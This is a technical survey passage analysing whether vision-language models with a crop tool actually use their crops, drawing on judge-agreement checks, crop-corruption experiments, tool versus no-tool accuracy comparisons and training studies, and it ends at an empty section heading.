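DeepEyes kept its lead over Pixel-Reasoner on V* under every judge that Liu and colleagues tried. Human disagreement with the judge is also unlikely to overturn that lead. If a kappa of 0.80 holds for each model, correcting every disputed relevance verdict in Pixel-Reasoner's favour would narrow the 24-point gap by about 18 points. The same correction for sufficiency would just close the 18-point gap there, but the errors would all have to run in one direction. DeepEyes's scores on one-object and two-object questions differ by about 65 points in both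 relevance and sufficiency, so disagreement is even less likely to overturn that difference.

The ranking on HR-Bench is much less certain. GPT-4o scores DeepEyes 2.6 to 5.7 points above Pixel-Reasoner on relevance at both resolutions and on sufficiency at 4K, but human annotators score Pixel-Reasoner higher in all three cases. GPT-4o and the annotators agree only on sufficiency at 8K, where both put Pixel-Reasoner ahead. HR-Bench also provides less evidence than its size suggests, since its 800 samples come from 200 images, with the answer options rotated, as *Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs* explains.

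Agreement between judge models can't replace a comparison with human judgments. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), three judge models compared how strongly pairs of generated images expressed a value. Their kappa was 0.55 with one another but only 0.12 to 0.30 with the human majority. People also disagreed a good deal among themselves (kappa 0.30) on that task, which is more subjective than judging whether a collar is visible.

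Judges do better on more factual tasks. *VRIQ* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to check whether models had correctly described what was in images of visual puzzles. GPT-5.2's kappa with human annotators was 0.86 over 1,045 descriptions.

Sufficiency also depends on the ability of whoever answers. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test for written reasoning, in which a judge sees the question and a model's reasoning but no image. The judge model answered correctly 76.4% of the time, and people 69.5%. A more capable judge may likewise find the answer in a crop where GPT-4o could not, so a sufficiency score could rise with no change in the crops.

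### Evidence that people marked in advance

The images in ViEBench, Li and colleagues' benchmark with hand-drawn evidence boxes, come from web searches and VisualProbe. They show urban scenes (32%), daily life (32%), industry (19%) and shops (17%). Professional annotators drew the boxes and wrote the questions and answers. They were told to write questions that nobody could answer confidently without the details in the box. Senior reviewers then checked every item, and the team revised or discarded those with an ambiguous box or reasoning they couldn't verify.

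Other benchmarks already had boxes around the evidence before ViEBench, which Li and colleagues present as the first with expert boxes for checking a model's crops. V* includes them, as *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) points out, although each of its relation questions has two boxes, which makes a crop harder to score. TreeBench has them for all 405 of its questions, according to *InSight-o3* (2025). ViEBench is more distinctive for comparing perception questions with ones that also require reasoning or outside knowledge.

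Li and colleagues count a crop as grounded if it contains more than half of the annotators' box or if more than half of the crop lies inside that box. The second condition avoids penalising tight crops, but a crop that shows only a fragment of the boxed region also counts as grounded, even if it doesn't show enough to answer the question. For example, if the box surrounds a whole dog, a crop of its tail counts as grounded.

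Li and colleagues sort rollouts into four outcomes according to whether the crop was grounded and whether the answer was correct. The table uses those outcomes to show how often each model was right after a grounded crop and after one that missed. It omits Thyme, which cropped on too few questions. The remaining percentages are still rough because each is based on only about 23 to 73 questions.

| Model | Perception: accuracy (%) | Perception: correct if grounded (%) | Perception: correct if not (%) | Reasoning: accuracy (%) | Reasoning: correct if grounded (%) | Reasoning: correct if not (%) |
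|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 79 | 93 | 68 | 60 | 68 | 55 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 77 | 82 | 69 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| Mini-o3 | 73 | 87 | 32 | 58 | 63 | 44 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74 | 90 | 35 | 71 | 85 | 45 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 81 | 95 | 36 | 74 | 81 | 53 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73 | 90 | 35 | 71 | 81 | 53 |

On reasoning questions, Pixel-Reasoner was almost equally accurate whether or not its crop landed on the evidence. On perception questions, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner were still right about two-thirds of the time when their crops missed the evidence. They may have read those answers from the full image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the base of both models, answered 74% of the perception questions correctly with no tool, although Li and colleagues intended the evidence to be too small to make out without zooming.

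On perception questions, Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models were right only about a third of the time after a miss, which may mean they depend more on their crops. But they also miss less often than DeepEyes, and the questions they do miss on may be unusually hard. If so, their accuracy on those questions would be low even if they ignored every crop.

Models often found the evidence but still answered incorrectly. Mini-o3's grounded score was 78% on both perception and reasoning questions, but the share of its rollouts with a grounded crop and a wrong answer rose from 10% on perception to 28% on reasoning. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model failing to combine the evidence into a conclusion. Misreading the crop is another possible cause. In one of Li and colleagues' published examples, Pixel-Reasoner enlarged the right child but said the standing child was sitting.

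## Corrupting the returned crops

Inspecting a crop can't show whether the model needed it to answer. Experimenters test this by letting the model call the tool as usual and then returning the wrong image, such as a patch of grass instead of the dog in the park.

Three groups have run versions of this test on the open models from the previous sections. Accuracy barely changed for some models and fell sharply for others, and both results are harder to interpret than they seem.

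### Wrong crops and wrong text

Liu and colleagues corrupted either the crops or the reasoning text in a rollout, leaving the other unchanged. They replaced crops with regions from elsewhere in the image and had GPT-4o insert a single error into the text. The visual effect is the change in accuracy from corrupting the crops, and the textual effect is the change from corrupting the text. They ran the models at temperature 0 and tested only rollouts that contained a crop.

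| Benchmark | Model | Visual effect (points) | p-value | Textual effect (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | DeepEyes | −1.05 | 0.69 | −13.09 | 0.0001 |
| V* | Pixel-Reasoner | −1.64 | 0.38 | −8.20 | 0.0001 |
| HR-Bench 4K | DeepEyes | −0.75 | 0.24 | −13.25 | <0.0001 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Pixel-Reasoner | −0.14 | 1.00 | −4.51 | <0.0001 |
| HR-Bench 8K | DeepEyes | +0.12 | 1.00 | −9.00 | <0.0001 |
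| HR-Bench 8K | Pixel-Reasoner | −0.55 | 0.61 | −3.16 | 0.004 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which is suited to comparing two conditions on the same questions. The test uses only the questions that the model answered correctly in one condition and incorrectly in the other. If the corruption neither helped nor hurt on balance, the answers would be equally likely to change in either direction. Under that assumption, the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

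A net effect near zero can therefore hide many flips that cancel out. To check for this, Liu and colleagues define two flip rates:

C2I = (questions that went from correct to incorrect) / N

I2C = (questions that went from incorrect to correct) / N

Here N is the number of rollouts. The net effect is I2C − C2I, and the total flip rate is I2C + C2I. The published effects and p-values are enough to work out the counts behind some of the results:

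| Test | Rollouts | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Total flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V*, wrong crop | 191 | 4 | 2 | 3.1 |
| DeepEyes, V*, text error | 191 | 33 | 8 | 21.5 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V*, wrong crop | 183 | 4 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V*, text error | 183 | 15 | 0 | 8.2 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K, wrong crop | 800 | 9 | 10 | 2.4 |

On HR-Bench 8K, wrong crops changed the correctness of 19 of DeepEyes's answers, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the total number of correct answers changed by only one. Even counting changes in both directions, wrong crops affected the correctness of no more than about 3% of answers in any of these three tests.

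So few answers flipped that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. For DeepEyes on V*, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3.5 points to a gain of about 1.5. GPT-4o had also judged DeepEyes's original crops sufficient in only 59% of V* rollouts, so in many of the others, the experiment only replaced one unhelpful image with another. But even if all four lost answers came from rollouts with sufficient crops, they would make up only about 4% of those rollouts.

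Liu and colleagues repeated the test with two other kinds of corruption. Replacing the crops with random noise lowered DeepEyes's V* accuracy by 0.52 points and raised Pixel-Reasoner's by 0.55. They also masked the relevant object in crops that contained it and a random area in crops that didn't. This lowered accuracy by 0.52 points for DeepEyes and 1.09 for Pixel-Reasoner. Across all three kinds of corruption and every subset of questions, the only statistically significant visual effect for these two models was a 2.0-point drop for Pixel-Reasoner on HR-Bench 8K's single-object questions when its crops were noise (p = 0.04). With about 40 such comparisons, chance alone could easily produce one result like that.

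The noise result explains a discrepancy in later citations. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the visual effect in Liu and colleagues' study as 0.52 points rather than 1.05. The first version of the study describes corrupting crops with noise, while the current version uses mislocalised crops for the main result and reports noise in an appendix. Both figures are for DeepEyes on V*, and they differ by one question out of 191.

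### Why the two effects are not comparable

The two corruptions differ too much in strength for 13.09 and 1.05 to show that DeepEyes relies on its text about twelve times as much as on its crops.

The instructions for inserting an error require GPT-4o to name one of the wrong options, change every mention of the relevant detail to the same wrong value, and leave everything else as it was. If the model wrote that the collar is blue, GPT-4o might change "blue" to "red" in the text just before the model's answer. A crop of grass removes evidence for "blue" but doesn't suggest "red" or any other wrong colour. The visual equivalent would be a crop of the same dog with its collar recoloured red, and none of the three groups tested anything like that.

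Even the text errors usually did not change the answer. DeepEyes had 170 correct answers on V* before the corruption and kept 137 of them (81%) after its reasoning was edited to support a wrong option. Pixel-Reasoner kept 145 of 160 (91%). Liu and colleagues write that the models appear "to rely solely on textual reasoning", but a model that did so should have followed the edited text much more often. More likely, both models took many answers from the full photograph, which stayed in the context throughout.

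Holding the text fixed also causes a problem. Liu and colleagues define the visual effect as the change in the answer when the crops change and the reasoning text does not. Suppose the model looked at the real crop and then wrote "the collar is blue". If that sentence stays in place when the crop is replaced, it still contains information from the real crop, so the measured visual effect misses any influence the crop had through the text.

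Wang and colleagues considered replaying finished rollouts with different images but rejected the idea because of this leak. Replaying only the box coordinates would avoid it, but the model could not respond to a bad crop by choosing another. They instead corrupted the crops while the model was running, so that it wrote everything after the first call with the wrong image in its context. Hou and colleagues also altered the crops during the run.

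### Changed thoughts, actions and answers

Hou and colleagues tested four kinds of corruption on V*. They masked the crop, replaced it with Gaussian noise or a random crop that didn't overlap the original, or removed it. For each, they counted how often the model's reasoning, its later tool calls and its final answer changed.

| Model | What changed | Masked (%) | Noise (%) | Random crop (%) | Removed (%) |
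|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Reasoning | 5.8 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepEyes | Later tool calls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepEyes | Answer | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Reasoning | 39.7 | 28.7 | 28.3 | 16.8 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Later tool calls | 18.3 | 17.3 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | Answer | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

These figures include all answer changes, even those from one wrong option to another, which Liu and colleagues' flip rates exclude. These figures don't show whether the changes raised or lowered accuracy.

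The final answers were stable in both models, but their intermediate steps differed. DeepEyes's reasoning stayed the same in at least about 94% of cases, and it almost never made a different call afterwards. Wang and colleagues publish a rollout in which DeepEyes was asked what a glove was made of. Before calling the tool, it wrote that rubber was a common material for gloves in food preparation and that it would zoom in to confirm this. The tool returned pure noise. DeepEyes then wrote that the glove was "indeed" made of a flexible material matching rubber, described its smooth texture, and answered "rubber".

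Pixel-Reasoner reacted much more often. Masking its crop changed its reasoning in 40% of cases and its later calls in 18%, but changed its answer in only 2%. The model therefore did not ignore its crops, but it may have gone back to the full photograph to reach the same answer.

Hou and colleagues don't say how large a difference in the reasoning counts as a change in their table. With noise, DeepEyes's answer changed on about 11 questions but its reasoning on only about 5, so on at least 6 questions the answer changed while the reasoning was counted as unchanged. The changes in Pixel-Reasoner's calls are also hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results, in which the model averaged 0.9 calls per question whether it received real crops, noise or blank images. If Pixel-Reasoner had retried its crop on 17% of questions, that average should have gone up.

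Hou et al. and Liu et al. both ran these tests partly to show that models they had trained to crop better react more strongly to corrupted crops.

### Random crops throughout the rollout

Wang and colleagues tested more models. Whenever a model called the tool on V*, they returned a crop of the requested shape from a random location in the same photograph. Such a crop looks more like a normal result than noise does, so the model has less reason to treat it as a malfunction. Each model could make up to 12 calls, and a rollout that used them all without answering counted as wrong.

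| Model | Accuracy, real crops (%) | Accuracy, random crops (%) | Change (points) | Calls per question, real crops | Calls per question, random crops | Rollouts reaching the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.8 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Thyme | 83.2 | 82.2 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 84.8 | 82.7 | −2.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 38.2 | −48.2 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 50.3 |
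| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 30.4 | −60.7 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | −64.2 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 84.8 |

The large drops in score are much bigger than the variation between runs. In two further runs with random crops, Mini-o3 scored 22.5% and 24.6%, Qwen3-VL-8B 36.1% and 28.8%, and Qwen3-VL-4B 46.1% and 42.9%.

The models split in much the same way on the other benchmarks. The table below gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. MME-RealWorld-Lite has 1,919 multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images of real scenes.

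| Model | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −0.9 | −1.6 | +1.3 | −0.1 |
| Thyme | −0.4 | +1.1 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −3.2 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −15.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | −20.8 | −28.7 | −36.9 | −14.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −37.5 | −38.5 | −37.4 | −21.3 |
| Mini-o3 | −56.4 | −57.4 | −52.6 | −50.4 |

### When accuracy does not change

Thyme lost only 1.0 point on V*, or two questions out of 191, because it averaged 0.1 calls per question and the experiment could affect at most about one rollout in ten. Those two questions could still be a tenth of the rollouts in which it received a crop. The test therefore shows that Thyme's accuracy on V* doesn't depend on cropping, but almost nothing about how Thyme uses a crop when it makes one.

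DeepEyes called the tool in most rollouts, so its result needs another explanation. (The table gives it 1.0 calls per question, though Wang and colleagues' count of rollouts without a call implies about 0.8.) Either the model ignored its crops, or it could already answer from the full photograph and a good crop would only have confirmed that answer. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that corrupting the crops won't change it.

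A model that used its crops should react when they are replaced with pure noise, even if it was already confident in its answer. DeepEyes rarely did, which suggests that it mostly ignored them. But it may have ignored them because it was already confident, so the two explanations are compatible. Separating them requires knowing how strongly the model favoured an answer just before it received the crop, which is part of what Wang and colleagues measure with Visual Evidence Gain.

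The effect of corrupting the crops can depend on the questions. Pixel-Reasoner lost only 2.1 points on V* but 15.1 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, where its accuracy fell from 64.4% to 49.3%. Testing it only on V* and HR-Bench, as Liu and colleagues did, could have suggested that its crops never matter much. DeepEyes, by contrast, stayed within 2 points of its normal accuracy on all five benchmarks.

### When accuracy collapses

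Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models clearly respond to what the tool returns. Wang and colleagues report that these models often detected that the crop didn't match their request and called the tool again. On the glove question, Mini-o3 wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove and would try a different box on the original image. Retrying is sensible after one bad crop, but it couldn't succeed here because every new call returned another random crop, and many rollouts continued until they reached the limit.

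Mini-o3 reached the limit in 84.8% of its rollouts, and Qwen3-VL-8B in 59.2%. Some of Mini-o3's rollouts must have ended in a correct answer after reaching the limit, because 23.6% were correct and only 15.2% stopped earlier. Mini-o3's average of 9.1 calls doesn't quite fit either, because it would be at least 10.2 if 84.8% of rollouts had made 12 calls. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

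To find out how much of the fall came from missing answers, they reran the test. This time, when a rollout reached the limit, they told the model it had no tool calls left and must answer immediately. The earlier random crops stayed in its context.

| Model | Random crops (%) | Random crops, forced answer (%) | Real crops (%) | Remaining fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38.2 | 69.6 | 86.4 | 16.8 |
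| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.4 | 73.0 | 91.1 | 18.1 |
| Mini-o3 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 87.8 | 51.2 |

Forcing an answer recovered about 70% of the drop for Qwen3-VL-8B and 65% for Qwen3-VL-4B, but only 20% for Mini-o3. Most of the drop for the Qwen3-VL models therefore came from rollouts that never produced an answer.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining fall at least partly to the loss of useful visual evidence, and acknowledge that other reactions may contribute. Those other reactions probably account for most of the fall. In the same study, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% on V* with no tool, and Mini-o3 scored 82.3%. If random crops only deprived the models of useful close-ups, accuracy should have fallen to about those levels. Instead, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 11 points below its no-tool result, and Mini-o3 scored 46 points below, at 36.6%. That is about what random guessing would achieve on V*, even though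 Mini-o3 still had the full photograph in its context.

The kind of corruption matters too, which also points to disruption. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% on V* with black images and 30.4% with random crops, and it reached the limit in 26.2% of rollouts with black images and 59.2% with random crops. Lost evidence alone wouldn't explain this gap, because a black image contains no more evidence than a random crop. Wang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong image misleads the model more easily than an obviously broken one. When Qwen3-VL-8B received a black image on the glove question, it apologised for a technical problem, described the glove from the original photograph and correctly answered "rubber". Mini-o3 didn't recover in this way, and black images reduced its accuracy even further, to 13.6%.

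Shao and colleagues raise a related objection to corrupting crops only at test time. A model trained with real crops may lose accuracy on corrupted ones because they are unfamiliar, rather than because it needed the lost information. They therefore train models that never receive crops.

Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL do use the crops causally, since their answers depend on what the tool returns. But the size of the fall overstates how much useful evidence the real crops supplied. In the park example, a model might have been able to read the collar's colour from the original photograph, but answered wrongly after receiving twelve pictures of grass.

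### Questions that need a closer look

These results are hard to interpret because the models can answer most of the questions in V* and HR-Bench without cropping. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem with 300 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes, such as street views, bookcases and maps. For 99% of the questions, the box around the target covers no more than 1% of the image. None of the nine models tested, which included large commercial ones, scored above 20% without tools. With a crop tool, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 16% to 56%, compared with 63% for a majority vote of three people.

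Chen and colleagues then replaced every returned crop with a black image of the same size, and concluded that success on these questions depends on the real crops. Black images can disrupt a model as well as deprive it of evidence, so the resulting drop in accuracy is open to the same doubts as before. But disruption can't explain why real crops raised Gemini's accuracy by 40 points. Not every model benefited this much. The 235B version of Qwen3-VL rose only from 8% to 11%, so it had little accuracy to lose when the crops were corrupted.

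## Comparing answers with and without the tool

The simplest way to measure what cropping adds is to run the same model on the same questions with and without the tool and compare its accuracy. Removing the tool also avoids a problem with fake crops, which can lead the model to make a long series of repeated calls.

Wang and colleagues compared accuracy with and without the tool for the same six models that they tested with random crops. For the runs with the tool, they used the system prompt and tool code from each model's official release. For direct answering, they disabled tool calls and used a short generic prompt to reason step by step instead. The weights and decoding settings were the same in both conditions. Each cell below gives the accuracy (%) without the tool, the accuracy with it, and the difference in points.

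| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 → 83.3 (0.0) | 76.4 → 75.0 (−1.4) | 72.6 → 72.0 (−0.6) | 42.9 → 42.9 (0.0) | 54.9 → 54.7 (−0.2) |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2 → 84.8 (+3.6) | 74.4 → 74.0 (−0.4) | 64.0 → 68.2 (+4.2) | 29.7 → 37.3 (+7.6) | 54.4 → 64.4 (+10.0) |
| Thyme | 80.2 → 83.2 (+3.0) | 74.7 → 78.3 (+3.6) | 68.2 → 73.0 (+4.8) | 43.7 → 46.2 (+2.6) | 48.9 → 55.2 (+6.3) |
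| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 → 86.4 (+4.4) | 80.1 → 80.1 (0.0) | 76.9 → 75.3 (−1.6) | 38.9 → 45.7 (+6.8) | 50.3 → 49.0 (−1.3) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 → 91.1 (+6.9) | 78.9 → 83.9 (+5.0) | 75.7 → 79.5 (+3.8) | 36.9 → 48.6 (+11.7) | 54.7 → 51.0 (−3.7) |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 → 87.8 (+5.5) | 72.0 → 76.8 (+4.8) | 67.4 → 73.2 (+5.8) | 33.7 → 55.0 (+21.3) | 53.6 → 65.5 (+11.9) |

DeepEyes gained nothing from its tool on any benchmark, which is consistent with its accuracy staying stable when the crops were random. The largest gain was Mini-o3's 21.3 points on VisualProbe, whose questions are open-ended. Accuracy was lower with the tool in seven of the 30 comparisons. Most of these drops were small, but Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.7 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, or about 70 of the benchmark's 1,919 questions. Wang and colleagues trace most of the gains on V* to a minority of rollouts in which a crop supplied useful evidence.

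Small differences in the table may not be repeatable. The table gives Mini-o3 a score of 87.8% on V* with the tool, but four runs averaged 85.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. If its score without the tool stayed at 82.3%, that average would reduce its gain from 5.5 points to 2.8.

### Direct accuracy depends on the prompt

Taking away the tool also changes the prompt, and for some models that seems to matter more than the crops. Thyme scored 6.3 points higher on MME-RealWorld-Lite with its tool than without it. But when Wang and colleagues gave it random crops on the same benchmark, it scored 56.2%, slightly higher than with real crops, so the content of the crops can't explain the gain. The gain more likely comes from Thyme answering better with its official system prompt than with the generic one.

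Pixel-Reasoner's results differed by benchmark. On VisualProbe, it scored 29.7% without the tool, 33.7% with random crops and 37.3% with real crops, so about half of the gain remained with random crops. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, real crops raised its score by 10 points, but random crops lowered it below its score without the tool.

A different prompt can reverse the result. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu et al., 2026) tested Thyme with a prompt that forbids code and asks for reasoning in text only. Thyme scored 83.8% on V* with this prompt and 82.7% with its tool, so the tool appeared to lower the score by 1.1 points, whereas Wang and colleagues had found a gain of 3.0. Thyme's scores with the tool were nearly the same in the two studies. Most of the disagreement comes from its scores without the tool, which were 83.8% in this study and 80.2% in Wang and colleagues'.

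The same thing happens with Qwen3-VL-8B, which three groups have measured on V*. Two of the measurements come from Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*

| Study | Without the tool (%) | With the tool (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 86.4 | 90.1 | 3.7 |
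| Wang and colleagues | 84.2 | 91.1 | 6.9 |
| Ma and colleagues | 82.7 | 90.1 | 7.4 |

The scores with the tool differ by at most a point, but the gain doubles from the first row to the last because the score without the tool falls. Results also differ on which model size benefits more. Wei and colleagues found a gain of 7.9 points on V* for Qwen3-VL-4B, more than twice the 8B model's, while Wang and colleagues found a larger gain for the 8B model. A difference of three or four points between two models' tool gains is therefore weak evidence that one of them uses its crops better.

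### Four ways the tool can change an answer

As in the tests with corrupted crops, a small difference in accuracy can hide corrections and new mistakes that cancel out. Ma and colleagues (ICML 2026) split the difference into four parts to show the corrections and new mistakes separately.

They begin by sorting the questions according to the model's direct answers. Let S be the questions it gets right without the tool and F the ones it gets wrong. Accuracy with the tool is then

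Acc(tool) = P(F) × P(right | F) + P(S) × P(right | S),

where "right" refers to the answer the model gives when the tool is available. Accuracy without the tool is simply P(S). Subtracting P(S) from both sides, and using the fact that P(right | S) − 1 = −P(wrong | S), gives the gap G between the two accuracies:

G = P(F) × P(right | F) − P(S) × P(wrong | S).

The first part is the share of questions that the tool condition fixes, and the second is the share that it breaks. In either case the model may or may not have called the tool, so each part divides in two:

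```
G =   P(F) × P(call | F)    × P(right | call, F)       fixed after a call
    + P(F) × P(no call | F) × P(right | no call, F)    fixed without a call
    − P(S) × P(call | S)    × P(wrong | call, S)       broken after a call
    − P(S) × P(no call | S) × P(wrong | no call, S)    broken without a call
```

Ma and colleagues name the four terms call gain, schema gain, call harm and schema harm. The schema is the tool's description in the prompt, and it can affect an answer even if the model never calls the tool.

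For example, suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. With the tool available, it corrects 8 of the other 40 after a call and 2 without one. It also gets 3 of the original 60 wrong after a call and 1 wrong without one. Its accuracy with the tool available is 60 + 8 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 66%, a gap of +6 points.

Each term is a product of three factors, which helps explain why it changes. Suppose the model called the tool on 32 of the 40 questions it had failed. The call gain is then 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.08. This gain would shrink if the model had failed fewer questions, called the tool on a smaller share of them, or succeeded less often when it called the tool. Only the last change would suggest that the model had become worse at using crops.

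The split adds up by definition, but it doesn't show that a crop caused any particular correction. In the example, the model called the tool on 32 failures and corrected 8 (25%), and it corrected 2 of the remaining 8 without a call (also 25%). The crops may therefore have contributed nothing, and the new prompt could have produced both kinds of correction. The equal rates don't prove this, because the model chooses when to call the tool and may do so on harder questions.

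*OpenVLHarness* (2026), a study of Qwen3-VL and GPT-6 models with several tools, includes a comparison of this kind. For each tool, it reports the change in accuracy separately for questions where the model used the tool and questions where it didn't. It describes the results as correlational for the same reason.

### Corrections and new mistakes

Guo and colleagues counted corrections and new mistakes for Thyme and DeepEyesV2, a code-writing successor to DeepEyes, only on questions where the model called its tool. The percentages below are for their benchmarks of real-world photographs, which include V* and HR-Bench.

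| Model | Right both ways | Wrong both ways | Fixed with the tool | Broken with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | 59.1 | 24.8 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| Thyme | 71.0 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 6.3 |

DeepEyesV2 had a net gain of about 2 points because new mistakes offset most of its corrections. Thyme's tool calls caused more mistakes than they corrected, but Thyme called the tool on only 255 of these questions, so its net loss was about nine answers. For both models, the most common result by far was a call on a question that the model could already answer without the tool.

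Some of the apparent corrections are due to chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly with or without the tool, comparing one attempt of each kind will show a correction a quarter of the time and a new mistake a quarter of the time. These cancel out in the overall accuracy gap but inflate the counts of both corrections and new mistakes. Ma and colleagues avoid random variation in the model's output by always taking the most probable next token, although a change of prompt can still change a borderline answer.

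To reduce this noise, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, sampled five answers to each question without tools. They classed a question as easy if at least four answers were correct and hard if at most one was, and excluded the rest when counting gains and harms. Even five samples can be misleading, since a question that the model gets right 30% of the time would count as hard about half the time.

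Access to tools changed the average accuracy of Thyme, DeepEyesV2, Hou and colleagues' CodeV, and Metis by between −0.5 and +0.8 points over five benchmarks and five runs. About 7.9% of DeepEyesV2's responses were correct answers to hard questions after tool use, but another 6.1% were wrong answers to easy ones. Only one of the five benchmarks, HR-Bench 4K, is about searching large images, so these averages are weak evidence of how cropping affects accuracy in the cases where it should help most.

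Other tools may correct more answers for each one they spoil. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) reports that an 8B model with cropping, image search and text search corrected many answers and made relatively few correct ones wrong, especially on benchmarks that require searching for information. Unlike a crop, which can only make existing details easier to see, a web search can supply facts that are not in the photograph.

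### What training changed

Ma and colleagues mainly wanted to know what models learn from reinforcement learning with a crop tool. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not been trained with such a tool before, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. The training set had 14,745 questions, about 80% of them from the data for Thyme and Mini-o3. They used an outcome-only reward and allowed at most five responses per rollout.

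Training took 1,600 updates. Every 80 updates, the model was tested with and without the tool on V*, both versions of HR-Bench and the three levels of VisualProbe. The table shows average scores over these six benchmarks in percent, and the gaps in percentage points.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL, before | Qwen2.5-VL, after | Qwen3-VL, before | Qwen3-VL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 69.3 |
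| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 74.2 |
| Gap | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.2 | +4.9 |
| Direct failures fixed when the model called | 9.7 | 13.2 | 41.1 | 36.6 |
| Direct successes broken when the model called | 39.8 | 4.4 | 15.7 | 6.8 |

Training improved both models' scores without the tool, by 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 16.3 for Qwen3-VL. With the tool, Qwen2.5-VL improved by 23.4 points, so its gap (the score with the tool minus the score without it) rose. Qwen3-VL improved by only 13.0 points with the tool, so its gap shrank, although it still did better with the tool than without it.

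To summarise the whole course of training, Ma and colleagues calculated how much of the total change, or drift, involved the tool. They obtained 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. It would be natural to read these as the tool's share of the final improvement, but they are ratios of areas:

tool ratio = A(tool) / (A(direct) + A(tool)).

A(direct) is the area between zero and the curve showing the change in direct accuracy since the start of training. A(tool) is the same area for the change in the gap. Rescaling the changes on each benchmark first keeps benchmarks with large swings from dominating the average. Areas below zero count as positive, so the ratio measures how much the gap moved, whether it grew or shrank.

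Suppose direct accuracy rises steadily by 10 points during training, while the gap between accuracy with the tool and direct accuracy falls steadily by 3. The areas are in the proportion 10 to 3, so the ratio is 3/13, or 0.23, even though the change in the gap reduced the final improvement with the tool to 7 points. Qwen3-VL, with a ratio of 0.22, is a similar case. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rise in the gap accounted for about 36% of the final improvement with the tool (8.4 of 23.4 points), somewhat more than its ratio of 0.30.

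The ratios are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.20 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.10 to 0.31 for Qwen3-VL. These intervals support the conclusion that direct accuracy changed more than the gap did, but not a ranking of the two models.

### Less harm, but few new corrections

The harm from having the tool available fell throughout training. At the start, calling the tool led Qwen2.5-VL to give wrong answers to about 40% of the questions it would otherwise have got right. By the end, this had fallen to 4%. Most of Qwen2.5-VL's reduction in total harm came from questions on which it didn't call the tool, while most of Qwen3-VL's came from questions on which it did.

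Corrections after a tool call increased early in training and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, while in Qwen3-VL they declined from the start. One reason is that fewer failures remained to correct. The share of failures that a call fixed changed little, from 9.7% to 13.2% in one model and from 41.1% to 36.6% in the other, with overlapping confidence intervals in both.

This doesn't quite prove that the models got no better at using crops. As training continues, the models learn to answer the easier questions without the tool, so the ones they still fail without it are harder. A model could improve its cropping and still fix the same share of these failures. Ma and colleagues therefore also followed the questions that each model had failed before training. The success rate on these questions after a tool call rose substantially, but by then the model could answer many of them without the tool,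 so the rise may not come from better cropping.

They found little improvement on questions that the model failed without the tool both at the start and at the later checkpoint. This set of questions also changes from one checkpoint to the next. A firmer test would take the questions that both the first and last versions of the model fail without the tool, and compare how often each version answers them correctly with a crop.

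### Training without the tool

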